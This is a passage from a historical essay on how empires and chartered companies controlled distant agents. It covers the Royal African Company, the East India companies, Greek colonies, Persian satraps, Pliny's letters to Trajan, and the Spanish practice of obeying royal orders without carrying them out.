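Agents like Phipps were only one of the Royal African Company's troubles before its collapse. *Bonding and the Agency Problem* (Carlos, 1994) describes a widespread view that self-interested managers did the chartered companies the most harm, and examines it using the company's archives for 1672 to 1691. *Principal Agent Relations and the Decline of the Royal African Company* (Norton, 2015) lists other troubles, namely expensive forts, large unpaid debts from West Indian planters, and unlicensed traders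 who ignored the company's monopoly. By 1692 the company owed about £150,000, more than the £111,100 it had raised at its foundation.

The economic historians Ann Carlos and Jamie Brown Kruse attribute the company's failure mainly to competition that its monopoly did not keep out, and regard bad agents and debts as secondary. Norton thinks this leaves out politics. The company was a principal to its factors but an agent of the crown, which had granted its monopoly. To defend that monopoly in London, it had to argue that the African trade needed forts, even though its unlicensed rivals traded from ships without them. The forts helped England establish itself on the coast, whether or not they paid for themselves. If Norton is right, some of what looks like poor control of distant agents resulted from the company's need to satisfy the crown.

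### Letting agents trade for themselves

The English East India Company found a cheaper way to make jobs worth keeping, which was to let its employees trade for themselves. By 1680 it had stopped trading between Asian ports on its own account and left that business to individuals. It also gave its officers and seamen space on its ships for private goods. *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu 2005) finds that private trade, combined with the threat of dismissal, made the company's contracts work, while salaries and pre-employment bonds served little purpose.

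Private trade fits the dismissal model well. Employees used company resources to trade for themselves, so a man who lost his post also lost much of what made that trade profitable. In the model, his income from private trade is the extra pay, B, and most of it came from his own dealings rather than the company's treasury. A trader who was making a fortune had far more to lose than one on a good salary, at least until he had made enough to go home.

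The arrangement worked less well with ships' captains. The company expected ships to stay in Asia for about six months, but many captains deliberately missed the season for sailing home to spend longer trading between Asian ports. London was six to eight months away, and years could pass before the company punished anyone.

Captains did not record private trading in their logs, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it from the ships' routes. They flagged a voyage as private trading if it stayed in Asia longer than the average for its season and doubled back to a port. They excluded simple shuttles between two ports, which might have been legitimate freight runs. Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, they flagged 288, or 27 per cent.

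As a check, they compared captains by experience, since a private trader needed to know local officials and markets. They flagged 66 per cent of voyages by captains who knew four or more of the regions they were visiting, against 18 per cent for captains who knew one. For captains with no relevant experience the figure was 26 per cent, perhaps because some of them missed the season by mistake. The method therefore probably flags some innocent voyages, and it would miss a captain who traded quickly and never doubled back.

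The company leased its ships, and the fees it owed for these delays may have consumed as much as 36 per cent of the profits in a sailing season. But the captains also connected markets that the company's own routes had left apart. When Erikson and Bearman remove the flagged voyages from the trading network of 1712, 1720 or 1728, the network splits into two unconnected parts. Removing an equal number of ordinary voyages to the same destinations does less damage. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to discover new ports that later joined the network.

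The directors had not planned any of this. They repeatedly demanded prompt returns and offered bonuses to captains who complied. Erikson (2014), in *Between Monopoly and Free Trade*, credits the company's success to its policy of allowing employees to trade for themselves, which suggests the directors had more foresight than the earlier study implies. The two accounts are compatible if the directors meant to give captains cargo space but not the extra months they spent in Asia. In that case, the captains took more autonomy than the company had granted them.

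The company may have found captains harder to discipline than factors because it did not fully control who became a captain. The owners of the leased ships could sell a captaincy, and a captain could pass it on to an heir. The company did not fully reform this system until the 1780s. By then it had already ended most of the captains' private trading, helped by the wealth and power it gained after its victory at Plassey, in Bengal, in 1757. Competition from other traders had also made the business less profitable. Ships still sailed to India round the Cape, so the company had tightened its control without faster messages.

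### A headquarters closer to the agents

The Dutch East India Company did not want to lose profits by letting its employees trade between Asian ports on their own account, so it set up a single Asian headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta, to supervise them. Officials there could inspect and punish factors elsewhere in Asia from much closer than Amsterdam.

However, the headquarters in Batavia was itself a distant agent. Erikson and Bearman summarise work by the sociologist Julia Adams, who found that officials there used their local knowledge and wide powers to keep things as they were and protect the income they already had. They failed to develop direct trade with China, and the city became a centre of consumption and corruption that absorbed profits.

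Adams also found that Dutch control broke down partly because of the English. Employees who had made money illegally in Asia needed a way to send it home, and the English company gave them more ways to do so. The Dutch company's discipline had depended on controlling the routes home, much as the Hudson's Bay Company's did, so a rival could weaken it by opening new routes, even if distance and message speed stayed the same.

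Private trade seems to have been very common despite the restrictions. *Private Trade and Elite Privilege* (2010), a study of the trial of Nicolaas Schaghen, a Dutch director in Bengal, reports that historians commonly believe everyone in the company took part. If so, the company bore the costs of private trade without the loyalty that permitting it might have encouraged.

Some controls did reduce desertion. In *Agents with Principles*, Wezel and Ruef (2017) analysed the records of more than half a million seafarers who worked for the Dutch company between 1700 and 1796. Monitoring reduced desertion when the company treated private trade as subordinate to its hierarchy. When the company gave private trade priority, social bonds between the men were more effective. Desertion is easier to count than theft, and sailors had fewer chances to enrich themselves than governors, so the finding may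 not extend to the top of the company.

Although the company had lost control and Hill describes it as largely irrelevant by 1700, it lasted another century. Knaap (2012) dates its dissolution to 31 December 1799, when it was heavily in debt and its possessions passed to the Dutch state. The authorities in Batavia remained loyal to the new government but resisted its policies by blocking officials who wanted liberal reforms.

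### From cargoes to populations

Governments could not simply copy these methods. Hill notes that the Colonial Office, the British department responsible for most of the colonies, could in theory have demanded bonds from governors. But many candidates in the later nineteenth century were younger sons with little money, and bonds would have excluded many of them. Cargo inspection was no help either, because governors who misused resources usually did so inside the colony rather than by shipping them out. Publishing appointments in the press put a governor's reputation at stake, though Hill doubts that this was enough.

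Settlers are harder still to fit into the model. A company could dismiss a factor, and he usually expected to go home with his savings. A colonist with a farm and grandchildren had no post to lose and had given no bond. He might also believe that the centre had no right to tax him or choose his rulers. An employer can reasonably call private fur trading misconduct, because the trader agreed not to do it. Calling a demand for self-government misconduct assumes that the centre's aims are the right standard, which is what the settlers dispute.

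The company records also measure control from the owners' side. By that measure, a slave-ship captain who followed every instruction was a well-controlled agent, and the company counted the people he carried as cargo. After Plassey, the English East India Company began to govern large numbers of people in India, and some of its employees turned from trade to extorting land taxes. Adam Smith attacked the company's fraud and abuse in 1776. The directors could check their accounts for missing goods, but an Indian farmer's losses did not appear there unless someone chose to report them.

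## Greek colonies, Persian satraps and Roman governors

In 433 BCE envoys from Corcyra, a Greek city on modern Corfu, told an assembly in Athens that colonists go out to be the equals of those who stay at home, not their slaves. Envoys from Corinth, which had founded Corcyra about three centuries earlier, replied that Corinth had done so to lead the colonists and receive proper respect from them. Thucydides reports both speeches in *History of the Peloponnesian War*. He admitted to composing speeches partly from what the occasion called for, so they are better evidence of what Greeks were prepared to argue than of what the envoys said. In his account, the Corinthians complain of insults and of a war over another colony, but never claim a right to tax Corcyra or appoint its officials.

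### Greek colonies

A founder, or oikist, led the settlers to a new Greek colony. The mother city usually chose him, often after consulting Apollo's oracle at Delphi. He set aside land for the gods, divided the rest among the settlers and normally stayed for life. After his death the settlers worshipped him as a hero. Most new cities had their own laws, officials and citizenship from the beginning. The founder was therefore the highest authority over the settlement from the start, with no superior at home to report to.

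The remaining ties were mostly religious and customary. Corinth's other colonies gave Corinthians special privileges at their festivals and let a Corinthian begin the sacrifices. Corcyra refused to do either, which Thucydides lists among Corinth's reasons for hating the colony. A colony that founded a colony of its own was also supposed to invite a founder from the original mother city. When Corcyra founded Epidamnus, on the coast of modern Albania, it invited a Corinthian.

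That courtesy later helped Epidamnus, a remote settlement, choose its own centre. In 435 BCE the city was losing a war against its exiled aristocrats and their allies, and Corcyra would not help. The Epidamnians asked the oracle whether they should hand their city to Corinth instead, and the god approved. They reminded Corinth that their founder had been Corinthian, and Corinth sent settlers and a garrison.

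Most of the Greek colonies' autonomy is hard to call delegation. A centre delegates when it grants a decision it could have kept, and most mother cities could not take powers back from their colonies without a war. So although the colonies had a great deal of autonomy, they do not show that centres grant wider powers to distant places. Distance might still explain why mother cities rarely tried to rule their colonies, but if so, we would expect them to have ruled the ones close to home.

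*Patterns of Relationship between Metropolis and Apoikia in Dorian Sicily* (Morakis, 2024) can be used to check this in Sicily, where several Greek cities founded colonies of their own.

| Colony and founding date | Mother city | Distance | Relationship, according to Morakis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrai, 664 BCE | Syracuse | 30 km | stronghold at first, later a city with close ties and some dependence |
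| Kasmenai, 644 BCE | Syracuse | about 40 km | the same |
| Akragas, 580 BCE | Gela | 75 km | independent and friendly |
| Kamarina, 598 BCE | Syracuse | 100 km | dependent; revolted around 553 BCE |
| Selinous, 628 or 651 BCE | Megara Hyblaea | opposite side of Sicily | independent and friendly |

Syracuse's two nearest colonies were also the ones it controlled most closely. Morakis thinks distance helped Kamarina to break away, as did its fertile plain, its trade and its settlers' dislike of the landowners who ruled Syracuse. But Akragas was closer to its mother city, Gela, than Kamarina was to Syracuse, and Gela left it alone. Gela and Akragas were both expanding inland at the expense of the indigenous population, so they had little reason to fight each other. Megara Hyblaea could not have controlled its colony Selinous from across the island, but Morakis doubts that it wanted to.

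Message delay can hardly have mattered over such short distances, since at the marching speeds in Scheidel's model an army from Syracuse could reach Kamarina in three to five days. Syracuse won the war and held the city for another sixty years. The evidence is also thin. Some scholars think Kamarina was independent from its foundation. Morakis argues against them mainly from Thucydides, who calls the war a revolt, and from another ancient remark that the city had once belonged to Syracuse.

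Corinth controlled some colonies more closely than it did Corcyra. Thucydides reports that it sent magistrates every year to Potidaea, in the northern Aegean, although he does not say what powers they had. Potidaea also paid tribute to Athens, and shortly before the Peloponnesian War the Athenians ordered it to send the magistrates away, pull down one of its walls and hand over hostages. Potidaea revolted, and according to Thucydides, 2,000 troops from Corinth and its neighbours arrived forty days later. Potidaea was farther from Corinth by sea than Corcyra was, so distance cannot explain why Potidaea accepted Corinthian officials while Corcyra refused even the ritual courtesies. Corcyra's fleet of 120 warships is a better explanation.

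Athens went further with its cleruchies, settlements abroad whose Athenian settlers kept their citizenship and owed Athens military service. One was on Lemnos, some 250 kilometres away across the Aegean, much farther than Kamarina was from Syracuse.

### Persian satraps

The Achaemenid kings of Persia (about 550–330 BCE) ruled from the Aegean to the Indus through satraps, and claimed final authority over the whole territory. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Achaemenid Satrapies* lists a satrap's duties as raising and forwarding taxes, recruiting troops, controlling local officials, putting down revolts and defending the province. The Persians mostly kept the administrative structures of the states they conquered. In Lydia, for example, a satrap replaced King Croesus, and the governors of Croesus's former provinces answered to the satrap. Whenever one of the greatest satrapies fell vacant, the court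 appointed a new satrap, probably always from the royal family or other privileged families. Lower posts could pass from father to son or stay with local rulers.

A satrap had much wider powers than a trading company's factor, and could use taxes and troops to rebel. According to Xenophon's *Cyropaedia*, the kings guarded against this by having the satrap govern the people and collect the tribute, while the garrison commanders in his province owed their posts to the king and answered only to him. A satrap who rebelled would therefore meet armed opposition even if no message had reached the capital. Xenophon has Cyrus, the founder of the empire, explain the arrangement before he appoints anyone, so that no satrap will discover it later and take it as a sign of personal distrust.

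Xenophon adds that an inspector toured the provinces with an army every year. He helped satraps in difficulty, humbled those growing rebellious, and checked that taxes were paid, the inhabitants protected and the land cultivated. He reported to the king any problems he could not fix himself. Sometimes the king recalled him before he arrived. World History Encyclopedia's *Ancient Persian Governors* cites the historian A. T. Olmstead for two further checks on the satrap, whose secretary and chief financial official also reported directly to the king.

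If a satrap slanted his letters, the king could compare them with reports from a general and a treasurer who had different interests, unless the three had colluded. It is uncertain how regularly any of this happened, because *Cyropaedia* is an idealised life of Cyrus, which Xenophon, a Greek, wrote more than a century and a half after Cyrus died. Xenophon does say, however, that the garrisons and inspections continued in his own day.

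Herodotus's *Histories* describes how the satrap Oroetes defied these controls. He governed Phrygia, Lydia and Ionia from Sardis, in western Anatolia, around 520 BCE. During the confusion before Darius became king, Oroetes killed a neighbouring governor and his son. When a royal messenger brought an order he disliked, he had the man ambushed on the way home, before he could report to the king, and hid the body and the horse. Darius decided against sending an army because he was new to power and Oroetes had a thousand Persian spearmen.

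Darius sent one nobleman, Bagaeus, with a bundle of letters under the royal seal. As Herodotus tells it, Bagaeus handed them one at a time to the royal scribe, an official every governor had, and watched the guards as the scribe read them aloud. Seeing that they were impressed, he produced a letter forbidding them to guard the satrap, Oroetes, and they lowered their spears. The last letter ordered them to kill him, which they did at once. The story is suspiciously neat, and Herodotus wrote it down about eighty years later. If its outline is right, the king's legal authority outweighed the satrap's command of the province only because the guards still respected the seal, and neither Darius nor Bagaeus could be sure of that until Bagaeus tested them.

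Cyrus the Younger, brother of a later king, got much further. He governed a large part of Anatolia, and according to Xenophon's *Anabasis*, he had the garrison commanders in his cities recruit Greek soldiers on the pretext that a neighbouring satrap, Tissaphernes, threatened them. The officers who should have restrained him were helping to build his army. In 401 BCE he marched it almost to Babylon, where he died in battle. Distance had given him time to prepare, but it also protected the king, who had months to collect his own forces after Tissaphernes guessed the army's purpose and rode to court to warn him.

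Messages could travel much faster than armies on the Persian royal road. Herodotus, in a description reproduced on the ancient history website Livius, counts 111 stages and about 2,500 kilometres from Sardis to the royal capital at Susa, a journey of some ninety days for an ordinary traveller. Royal messages went by relay, with a fresh horse and rider for each day's stretch. *The Surprising Origins of the Postal Service*, a popular account, estimates that the relay covered the whole route in seven to nine days. That is roughly 280 to 360 kilometres a day, compared with the 80 that Crooks and Parsons give for a Roman courier. Clay tablets from Persepolis confirm that the relay existed, but Herodotus does not say how long it took, so the estimate may reflect its fastest times.

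Colburn (2013), in *Connectivity and Communication in the Achaemenid Empire*, cites the road network and the relay to challenge the common assumption that the empire's size impeded communication. A satrap at Sardis could perhaps have received an answer from Susa within three weeks. At Scheidel's marching speeds, troops from Susa would have needed three to four months to reach him. If Colburn is right, slow messages are a poor explanation for the satraps' wide powers. The king needed someone at Sardis who could raise and command troops, because he could not get his own there in time.

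The king's distance from his satraps also changed with the seasons. Salaris (2025), in *‘Royal’ road, ‘royal’ needs*, describes the court's regular moves between capitals such as Susa and Persepolis as a method of government, because kings met local elites and received delegations along the way. One ancient estimate of the travelling party is 20,000 people. Few overseas empires could move their governing centre through the provinces in this way.

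Most of the stories about satraps come from Greeks, who knew the western provinces best. Historians have to reason about the eastern provinces by analogy with the west. Encyclopaedia Iranica rejects Herodotus's list of twenty satrapies because its order makes no geographical sense and it conflicts with every other source. The Persian kings listed their lands in inscriptions, but later kings added names to suggest that the empire was still growing when it was not.

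### Roman governors

Roman governors also had to act before they could consult Rome. When Boudica led a revolt in Britain in 60 or 61 CE, the governor, Suetonius Paulinus, fought the war on his own judgement, and Rome reviewed his conduct afterwards. Tacitus reports in his *Annals* that the province's procurator, a financial official whom the emperor appointed separately, wrote to Rome that the fighting would not end until someone replaced Paulinus. The emperor Nero sent a freedman to investigate, and Paulinus later lost his command.

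The letters of Pliny the Younger give a very different impression. Pliny, a senator with long experience of public finance, governed Bithynia and Pontus, in what is now northern Turkey, from about 110 to 112 CE. About a hundred letters between him and the emperor Trajan survive from his time there. In some, Pliny asks about trivial matters, such as whether the town of Prusa may build a new bath-house and whether Amastris may cover a stinking sewer.

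Pliny could not have expected quick answers from Trajan. The land route from Rome to Nicomedia, one of the main cities in his province, was roughly 1,800 kilometres, not counting the Adriatic crossing. A courier covering 80 kilometres a day would have taken more than three weeks each way, so an answer could hardly arrive in under seven weeks, even if Trajan replied at once. Bad weather or a busy emperor would have made the wait longer.

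While the governor Pliny was elsewhere in the province, a fire in Nicomedia destroyed many houses and two public buildings. The city had no pump or bucket for fighting fires, and bystanders watched without helping. Pliny ordered equipment on his own authority, then asked the emperor Trajan whether he might set up a company of 150 firemen, promising to admit only firemen and to supervise them. Trajan refused, writing that such societies had caused unrest in that province before and soon turned into political clubs, whatever their original purpose. He wanted property owners to use the equipment themselves and call on the crowd for help. Pliny thus met the urgent need without waiting for Trajan, who decided the question that touched on his general policy.

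In the other exchange, Pliny had already executed people by the time he consulted Trajan. People had brought accusations against Christians, and he was unsure of the procedure. He asked each of the accused three times whether they were Christians, threatening them with death, and executed those who persisted, except for Roman citizens, whom he listed for transfer to Rome. Then an anonymous list of names appeared. Pliny released those who denied being Christians and proved it by worshipping the gods and cursing Christ. He also tortured two enslaved women who held a position in the church. He then adjourned the trials and wrote to Trajan, who approved of what he had done. Trajan replied that no general rule was possible, but that Pliny should not hunt Christians down, should pardon those who worshipped the gods, and should ignore anonymous accusations.

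The pattern makes some sense in terms of the drift example, because the right answer about a sewer barely changes in two months and Pliny lost little by waiting for a reply. When waiting would have defeated the purpose, he acted first. After his wife's grandfather died, he gave her a permit to travel by the imperial post, which was meant for official business. He told Trajan afterwards, explaining that a visit of condolence had to be prompt, and Trajan agreed.

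Trajan did not always want Pliny to consult him. When Pliny asked about a badly built theatre at Nicaea, Trajan answered that the man on the spot was the best judge. On another occasion he reminded Pliny that he had picked him for his good sense so that Pliny would settle such things himself. Pliny seems to have been reluctant to accept delegated authority, whereas in Fehr, Herz and Wilkening's experiment the principals were reluctant to delegate it. He may have wanted protection in case a decision went wrong, or been showing his loyalty.

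Pliny was also an unusual governor. Bithynia normally received its governors by lot, but Trajan had chosen him specially to deal with its cities' disordered finances. Their letters may therefore show how an emperor supervised a special mission, and other governors may have written far less often.

They are still important to a long-running debate about how emperors governed. In *The Emperor in the Roman World* (1977), Fergus Millar argued that emperors were largely passive, spending much of their time answering letters, petitions and embassies, and that most initiative came from those below them. If so, governors and cities decided a great deal themselves by not asking the emperor. Keith Hopkins objected in a 1978 review that Millar had based his account too closely on the surviving sources. Jochen Bleicken replied in 1982 that emperors acted on their own initiative more than Millar allowed.

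Pliny's case partly supports both sides. Most of the exchanges start with a question from him, as Millar would expect. But Trajan took the initiative in sending him, and Pliny says that he had banned political associations on Trajan's instructions. Emperors seem most likely to have set policy through appointments and general instructions and otherwise waited for questions, though the balance must have varied between emperors. Distance need not explain an emperor's passivity, since Crooks and Parsons warn against assuming that early empires wanted as much control as modern states do.

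The surviving evidence probably exaggerates how much of Roman government consisted of answering requests. Cities carved emperors' favourable replies on stone and had no reason to do the same with refusals. Pliny's correspondence with Trajan survived in a single ancient manuscript, which scholars found in Paris around 1500 and which is now almost entirely lost. No comparable file survives for any other governor of the period. The speeches of Dio of Prusa give a local view of Bithynia, but Dio was a rich politician who had dealings with Pliny and Trajan, whereas the two women Pliny tortured left no account of his government.

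## Spanish America: orders received and not carried out

Pliny usually asked Trajan before he acted, whereas officials in Spanish America often wrote home after receiving an order to explain why they had not carried it out. Spanish law allowed this within limits, and officials used the phrase *obedezco pero no cumplo* ("I obey but do not execute").

### From the king to the local magistrate

The king governed Spanish America and the Philippines through the Council of the Indies, set up in 1524. Gaudin (2017), in *Governing the Spanish Empire from a Distance*, describes the council as a small office in the royal palace in Madrid, with two secretaries, about twenty employees and eight councillors, almost all of them jurists. Viceroys in Mexico City and Lima represented the king, and governors had much the same powers in outlying districts such as the Philippines. Each viceroy or governor worked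 with an audiencia, a high court that also advised him and took over the government if he died suddenly. District magistrates and town councils handled everyday matters such as the food supply.

A viceroy looked more powerful than he was. Phelan points out in *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (2018, the Spanish translation of a 1960 article) that the crown itself appointed the audiencia's judges and the treasury officials, who wrote to the Council directly. So did bishops, town councils and rich colonists. Like a Persian satrap whose secretary reported to the king, a viceroy therefore could not control what Madrid heard about him. This arrangement caused constant quarrels over who was in charge of what.

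An exchange of letters with the Council took one to two years. The Council also depended for information on people like Juan Díez de la Calle, a clerk there from 1624 to 1662, who compiled descriptions of the Americas without ever having seen them. Gaudin finds that he relied on about ten reference books, some of them old, and on letters from overseas. The letter writers typically asked for a favour, such as a promotion, and then supplied some information. Phelan adds that the Council often sent one decree to every audiencia in the empire, and sometimes treated the Philippines as if they were another Mexico. Many orders would therefore have suited local conditions badly even if they had arrived quickly.

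### Obeying without executing

Phelan traces the formula to a Roman legal idea that a prince cannot will an injustice. By saying "I obey", an official accepted the king's right to command. By adding "I do not execute", he took responsibility for postponing the order until the king had learned facts he might not have known when he signed it. The king kept formal authority, but in the meantime the official had real authority over what happened.

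The formula was already part of Castilian law in the late Middle Ages, before the overseas empire, and is the subject of González Alonso's *La fórmula "Obedézcase pero no se cumpla" en el Derecho castellano* (1980). The crown deliberately took it to the Americas. *Palabras que no fueron olvidadas* (Angeli, 2012) quotes a royal order of 1508 to Diego Colón, the son of Christopher Columbus, in which the king admitted that he might sign letters without being well informed. If one of them would harm the royal service, Colón was to obey it, delay carrying it out, and promptly inform the king so that he could send a new decision.

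An official who suspended an order had to justify himself to the Council at once. The Council could then reissue the order unchanged or amend it, and he could suspend it again. Each exchange took one to two years, so two rounds would keep an unwelcome law out of force for two to four. But the Council could reprimand, demote, dismiss or imprison an official who used the formula unwisely.

The written law also set limits. Under a compilation of 1628, judges were to set aside decrees obtained by lying to the king or hiding facts from him. The *Recopilación*, the crown's 1681 code for the Indies, required officials to carry out a decree despite protests unless the damage would be irreparable or scandalous. It also required them to carry out laws favouring the Indians despite any appeal.

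An unexecuted law is not always an example of the formula, since some colonists never heard of the law and others broke it. It can also be hard to tell what the crown wanted. Hamnett (2017), in *Negotiation, Networks, Linkages*, describes how Philip II told Francisco de Toledo, the viceroy of Peru, in 1569 to put an end to the colony's textile workshops. Toledo looked into what the colony needed, set the order aside, and in 1577 issued his own regulations, meant to improve working conditions. In 1596 the king told a later viceroy to forbid new workshops but let the existing ones continue. The crown had taken 27 years to accept part of what Toledo had done. Hamnett cannot tell whether the crown seriously meant to close the workshops or was restating a principle. If it was restating a principle, Toledo had defied very little.

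### The New Laws in Mexico and Peru

On 20 November 1542 the emperor Charles V, who was also king of Castile, issued the New Laws in Barcelona to restrict the encomienda. This grant entitled a colonist to tribute from indigenous communities in return for defending them and converting them to Christianity. The grant holders, called encomenderos, had treated these communities violently, and the indigenous population was falling. The laws banned forced personal service and the inheritance of encomiendas.

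Charles sent Francisco Tello de Sandoval to Mexico to put the laws into effect. Tello proclaimed them, suspended the most radical clauses, and reported to the Council. In 1545, after Tello and many others had asked him to, Charles revoked the clause that abolished the encomiendas.

In Peru the task fell to Blasco Núñez Vela, the first viceroy, who travelled out with the judges of a new audiencia. The judges wanted to study conditions before acting, but Núñez Vela quarrelled with them in Panama, went on ahead, and began enforcing the laws while rejecting every petition against them. The encomenderos rallied behind Gonzalo Pizarro, whose brother Francisco had led the conquest of Peru. When the judges arrived, they accepted the colonists' petition as valid, but the viceroy ignored them. Most of the judges eventually supported Pizarro, though Pedro Ortiz de Zárate refused to sign the papers that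 made Pizarro governor.

The dates, most of them from the letters that Angeli quotes, show how far events ran ahead of the correspondence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November 1542 | Charles V issues the New Laws |
| 2–3 August 1544 | Pizarro asks the viceroy and judges to suspend the laws until the king has heard the colonists |
| about September 1544 | Pizarro draws up a formal petition in the name of Peru's towns |
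| 1545 | Charles V revokes the clause on encomiendas |
| 18 January 1546 | Pizarro's side wins the battle of Añaquito and kills the viceroy |
| 16 February 1546 | Charles V writes to Pizarro, blaming the viceroy's harshness |
| 26 September 1546 | Pedro de La Gasca, the emperor's envoy, writes to Pizarro that he brings the revocation and the power to pardon |
| 23 January 1547 | La Gasca's messenger reaches Lima |
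| 9 April 1548 | La Gasca defeats Pizarro near Cuzco |

Some 28 months passed between the petition and the messenger's arrival in Lima. Slow ships explain only part of the delay, since Angeli describes the emperor as hesitating for two years. Pizarro's forces killed the viceroy in battle while he was defending a law whose main clause Charles had already revoked. Four weeks later Charles, who could not yet have heard the news, assured Pizarro that neither he nor his followers had meant disloyalty by resisting the viceroy.

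Faster mail might have saved Núñez Vela. But Tello was also an ocean away from the Council, and he avoided a revolt by suspending the clauses most likely to cause one. Their situations differed, because Mexico already had a viceroy, while the conquerors of Peru had been fighting one another for years. Still, the judges in Lima had urged Núñez Vela to wait, and the law allowed him to.

Historians disagree about how seriously to take the rebels' legal case. Guillermo Lohmann Villena argued in 1977 that the rebels had used medieval doctrines nobody still believed as cover for a seizure of power. Angeli replies that the doctrines were current law, and that Pizarro followed the proper steps until the emperor granted the petition, but then kept fighting. Angeli seems to be right about the law, since the crown was still printing the same rule in its codes decades later. The emperor's mild words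 are weaker evidence, because he had a practical reason to treat the revolt as a petition. La Gasca explained the reason to Pizarro, saying that the colonists had joined him to protect their property and no longer needed him now that they had a pardon and the revocation.

The communities that paid the tribute fared much the same in both places, because the encomenderos kept their grants, in Mexico through a suspension of the law and in Peru through a war. When an official reported that a law did not suit local conditions, those conditions could include the wishes of the people the law was meant to restrain.

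### Conflicting orders and the trial afterwards

Phelan argued that the gap between law and practice was a working part of Spanish government, not a defect in it. He took the idea from Andre Gunder Frank's study of Soviet industry. In Frank's model, superiors issue more demands than anyone can meet and do not rank them clearly. Subordinates choose which to satisfy but remain answerable for all of them, so they try to guess which their superiors care about most.

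His main example comes from Mexico. An epidemic in 1576–1579 killed a large part of the indigenous population, while the number of Spaniards and people of mixed descent kept growing. The cities depended on food that drafted indigenous labourers produced. In November 1601 and again in May 1609 the crown ordered drastic cuts in the labourers' burdens. The viceroys and the audiencia accepted that the labourers needed relief, but they expected the cuts to bring famine to the cities, so they obeyed the orders but did not carry them out. The crown had told them both to protect the Indians and to keep the colony productive, and they gave priority to production.

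The theory is plausible but hard to test, because an enforced law and an ignored one both fit it. A stronger version would predict which orders the Council would insist on. Phelan presented the essay as a trial run with little new evidence. His Soviet comparison also weakens the case for distance as the main cause, since Soviet managers chose which orders to follow even though Moscow could telephone them. Phelan thought that distance still gave Spanish officials more freedom than Soviet managers had, because a year or two might pass before anyone objected.

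Two kinds of inquiry limited this freedom. The residencia was a public trial that every crown appointee except the clergy faced on leaving office. A specially appointed judge heard all charges of illegal conduct and the defence, passed sentence, and sent his findings to the Council for review. Heavy fines, confiscation of property and prison were common sentences in serious cases. The visita was a secret inspection that could begin at any time, usually in a crisis, and could cover one official or a whole viceroyalty. An inspector on a general visita could question anyone from the viceroy down, and it was debatable whether he or the viceroy ranked higher during the inspection.

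Both inquiries reduced the problem of distance by sending the judge to the witnesses, but this made the judge a distant agent too. The Council often reversed or altered sentences from the Americas, which suggests to Phelan that some judges were biased and some defendants had influential friends at court. Either would weaken the threat of punishment, much as a low chance of detection does.

The Marquis of Montesclaros, viceroy of Peru from 1607 to 1615, compared these inquiries to gusts of wind in the street, which stir up dust and rubbish and make everyone cover their heads. He was liable to such inquiries himself, so he was hardly neutral. Phelan replies that officials never forgot that an inquiry was possible, however selectively the Council used it. Counting convictions would not show whether inquiries deterred misconduct, since officials who stayed honest out of fear left no misconduct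 to find. The residencia may also have unintentionally weakened enforcement. If colonists could bring charges against a departing magistrate, he had some reason not to enforce laws that powerful colonists hated.

### Justice, bargaining and petitions

The historian Alejandro Cañeque objects to Phelan's treatment of the empire as a bureaucracy. Golding's review of *The King's Living Image*, Cañeque's 2004 book on the viceroys of Mexico, sets out his case. Spain had no standing army or extensive central administration in the Americas. People there thought of the kingdom as a body, with the king as its head and institutions as its other parts, and they believed he had a duty to rule justly. A viceroy who suspended an unjust order was therefore doing what the king was presumed to want. Cañeque grants that officials could abuse the formula but denies that its purpose was to get round the law.

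If Cañeque is right, the king and his viceroy both answered to a standard of justice that neither had set, and an official could suspend an order and still serve the king loyally. This complicates principal-agent models, which measure an official's conduct against the centre's aims. But it is hard to tell from a letter to Madrid whether an official was sincere, because a self-interested one would have written much the same letter.

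Cañeque also differs from older accounts on why so many offices had overlapping powers. Phelan, following the historian Clarence Haring, thought the crown had arranged the overlap to stop any one official from becoming too strong. According to Hamnett's summary, Cañeque attributes it to Castilian political tradition combined with American conditions, not to a system of checks and balances. Both explanations could be partly true, since the crown might have inherited the overlap and then found it useful.

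In *Bargaining for Absolutism*, Irigoin and Grafe (2006) find that the Spanish crown's treasuries moved revenue widely between regions within the Americas instead of sending it to Madrid, and that local people had a great deal of say in how they spent it. They argue against the common picture of a centralised monarchy that drained its colonies. The crown barely controlled these transfers, but it made the final decision in disputes. Colonists therefore had a stake in the empire, although they bargained through officials and petitions and had no elected assemblies like those in the English colonies.

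Irigoin and Grafe find similar bargaining in Spain. Castile's cities negotiated with the king over taxes, first in the Cortes, the kingdom's representative assembly, and later directly. Even after they agreed on a tax, the crown had almost no control over how local authorities collected it. Officials and subjects there also obeyed orders without complying with them. In the 1620s and 1630s the king's chief minister, the Count-Duke of Olivares, tried and failed to strengthen royal control over Spain's regions. The crown could not easily impose its will on people a few days' ride from Madrid, so the ocean cannot be the basic reason it bargained with colonists. The ocean did lengthen delays, so that a suspension that lasted weeks in Castile could last years in Peru.

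In *We, the King*, a study of how the crown made its decrees in the sixteenth century, Adrian Masters argues that virtually all royal decrees for the Indies started as petitions from subjects, and that ministers often copied a petition's wording straight into the decree. This challenges the bargaining view, which still assumes that orders began in Madrid and met resistance later. In the 1580s, for example, the Council had to decide whether men of mixed Spanish and indigenous descent could become priests in Peru. The ministers showed no clear preference. The Augustinian friars opposed the idea, but Pedro Rengifo argued for it and won, perhaps because he submitted an impressive dossier.

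The number of decrees makes it more plausible that ministers were mostly responding to requests. In 1624 a legal scholar counted some 300,000 decrees, most of them about minor privileges. Eight councillors could hardly have thought up so many rules for places they had never visited. Petitions would also explain why decrees contradicted one another, since rival petitioners asked for opposite things.

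They also suggest that suspending a decree under this formula gave people a chance to reply when it rested only on their opponents' story. A lawyer writing from Peru in 1546 said the New Laws came about because clergymen who claimed first-hand knowledge of the Indies had misled the emperor. Distance made such one-sided decrees more likely, because a colonist in Lima might learn of a rival's request only when the decree arrived.

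Masters shows that people of all ranks, including Indigenous communities, could petition the crown directly about matters of government. But access was far from equal, because letters could be lost to hurricanes or pirates and agents at court sometimes altered them. Masters does not cover how officials carried out the decrees, and a viceroy might suspend a favourable law that a community had won in Madrid.

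The crown could still enforce its orders at any distance when it was determined and its servants were united. In 1767 it expelled the Jesuits, a powerful religious order, from all its territories, although letters still crossed the Atlantic under sail. Hamnett cites this as evidence that absolute government could act decisively, especially when civil and church authorities agreed. But an expulsion is a single, visible act, and carrying it out takes much less local knowledge than enforcing a labour law.

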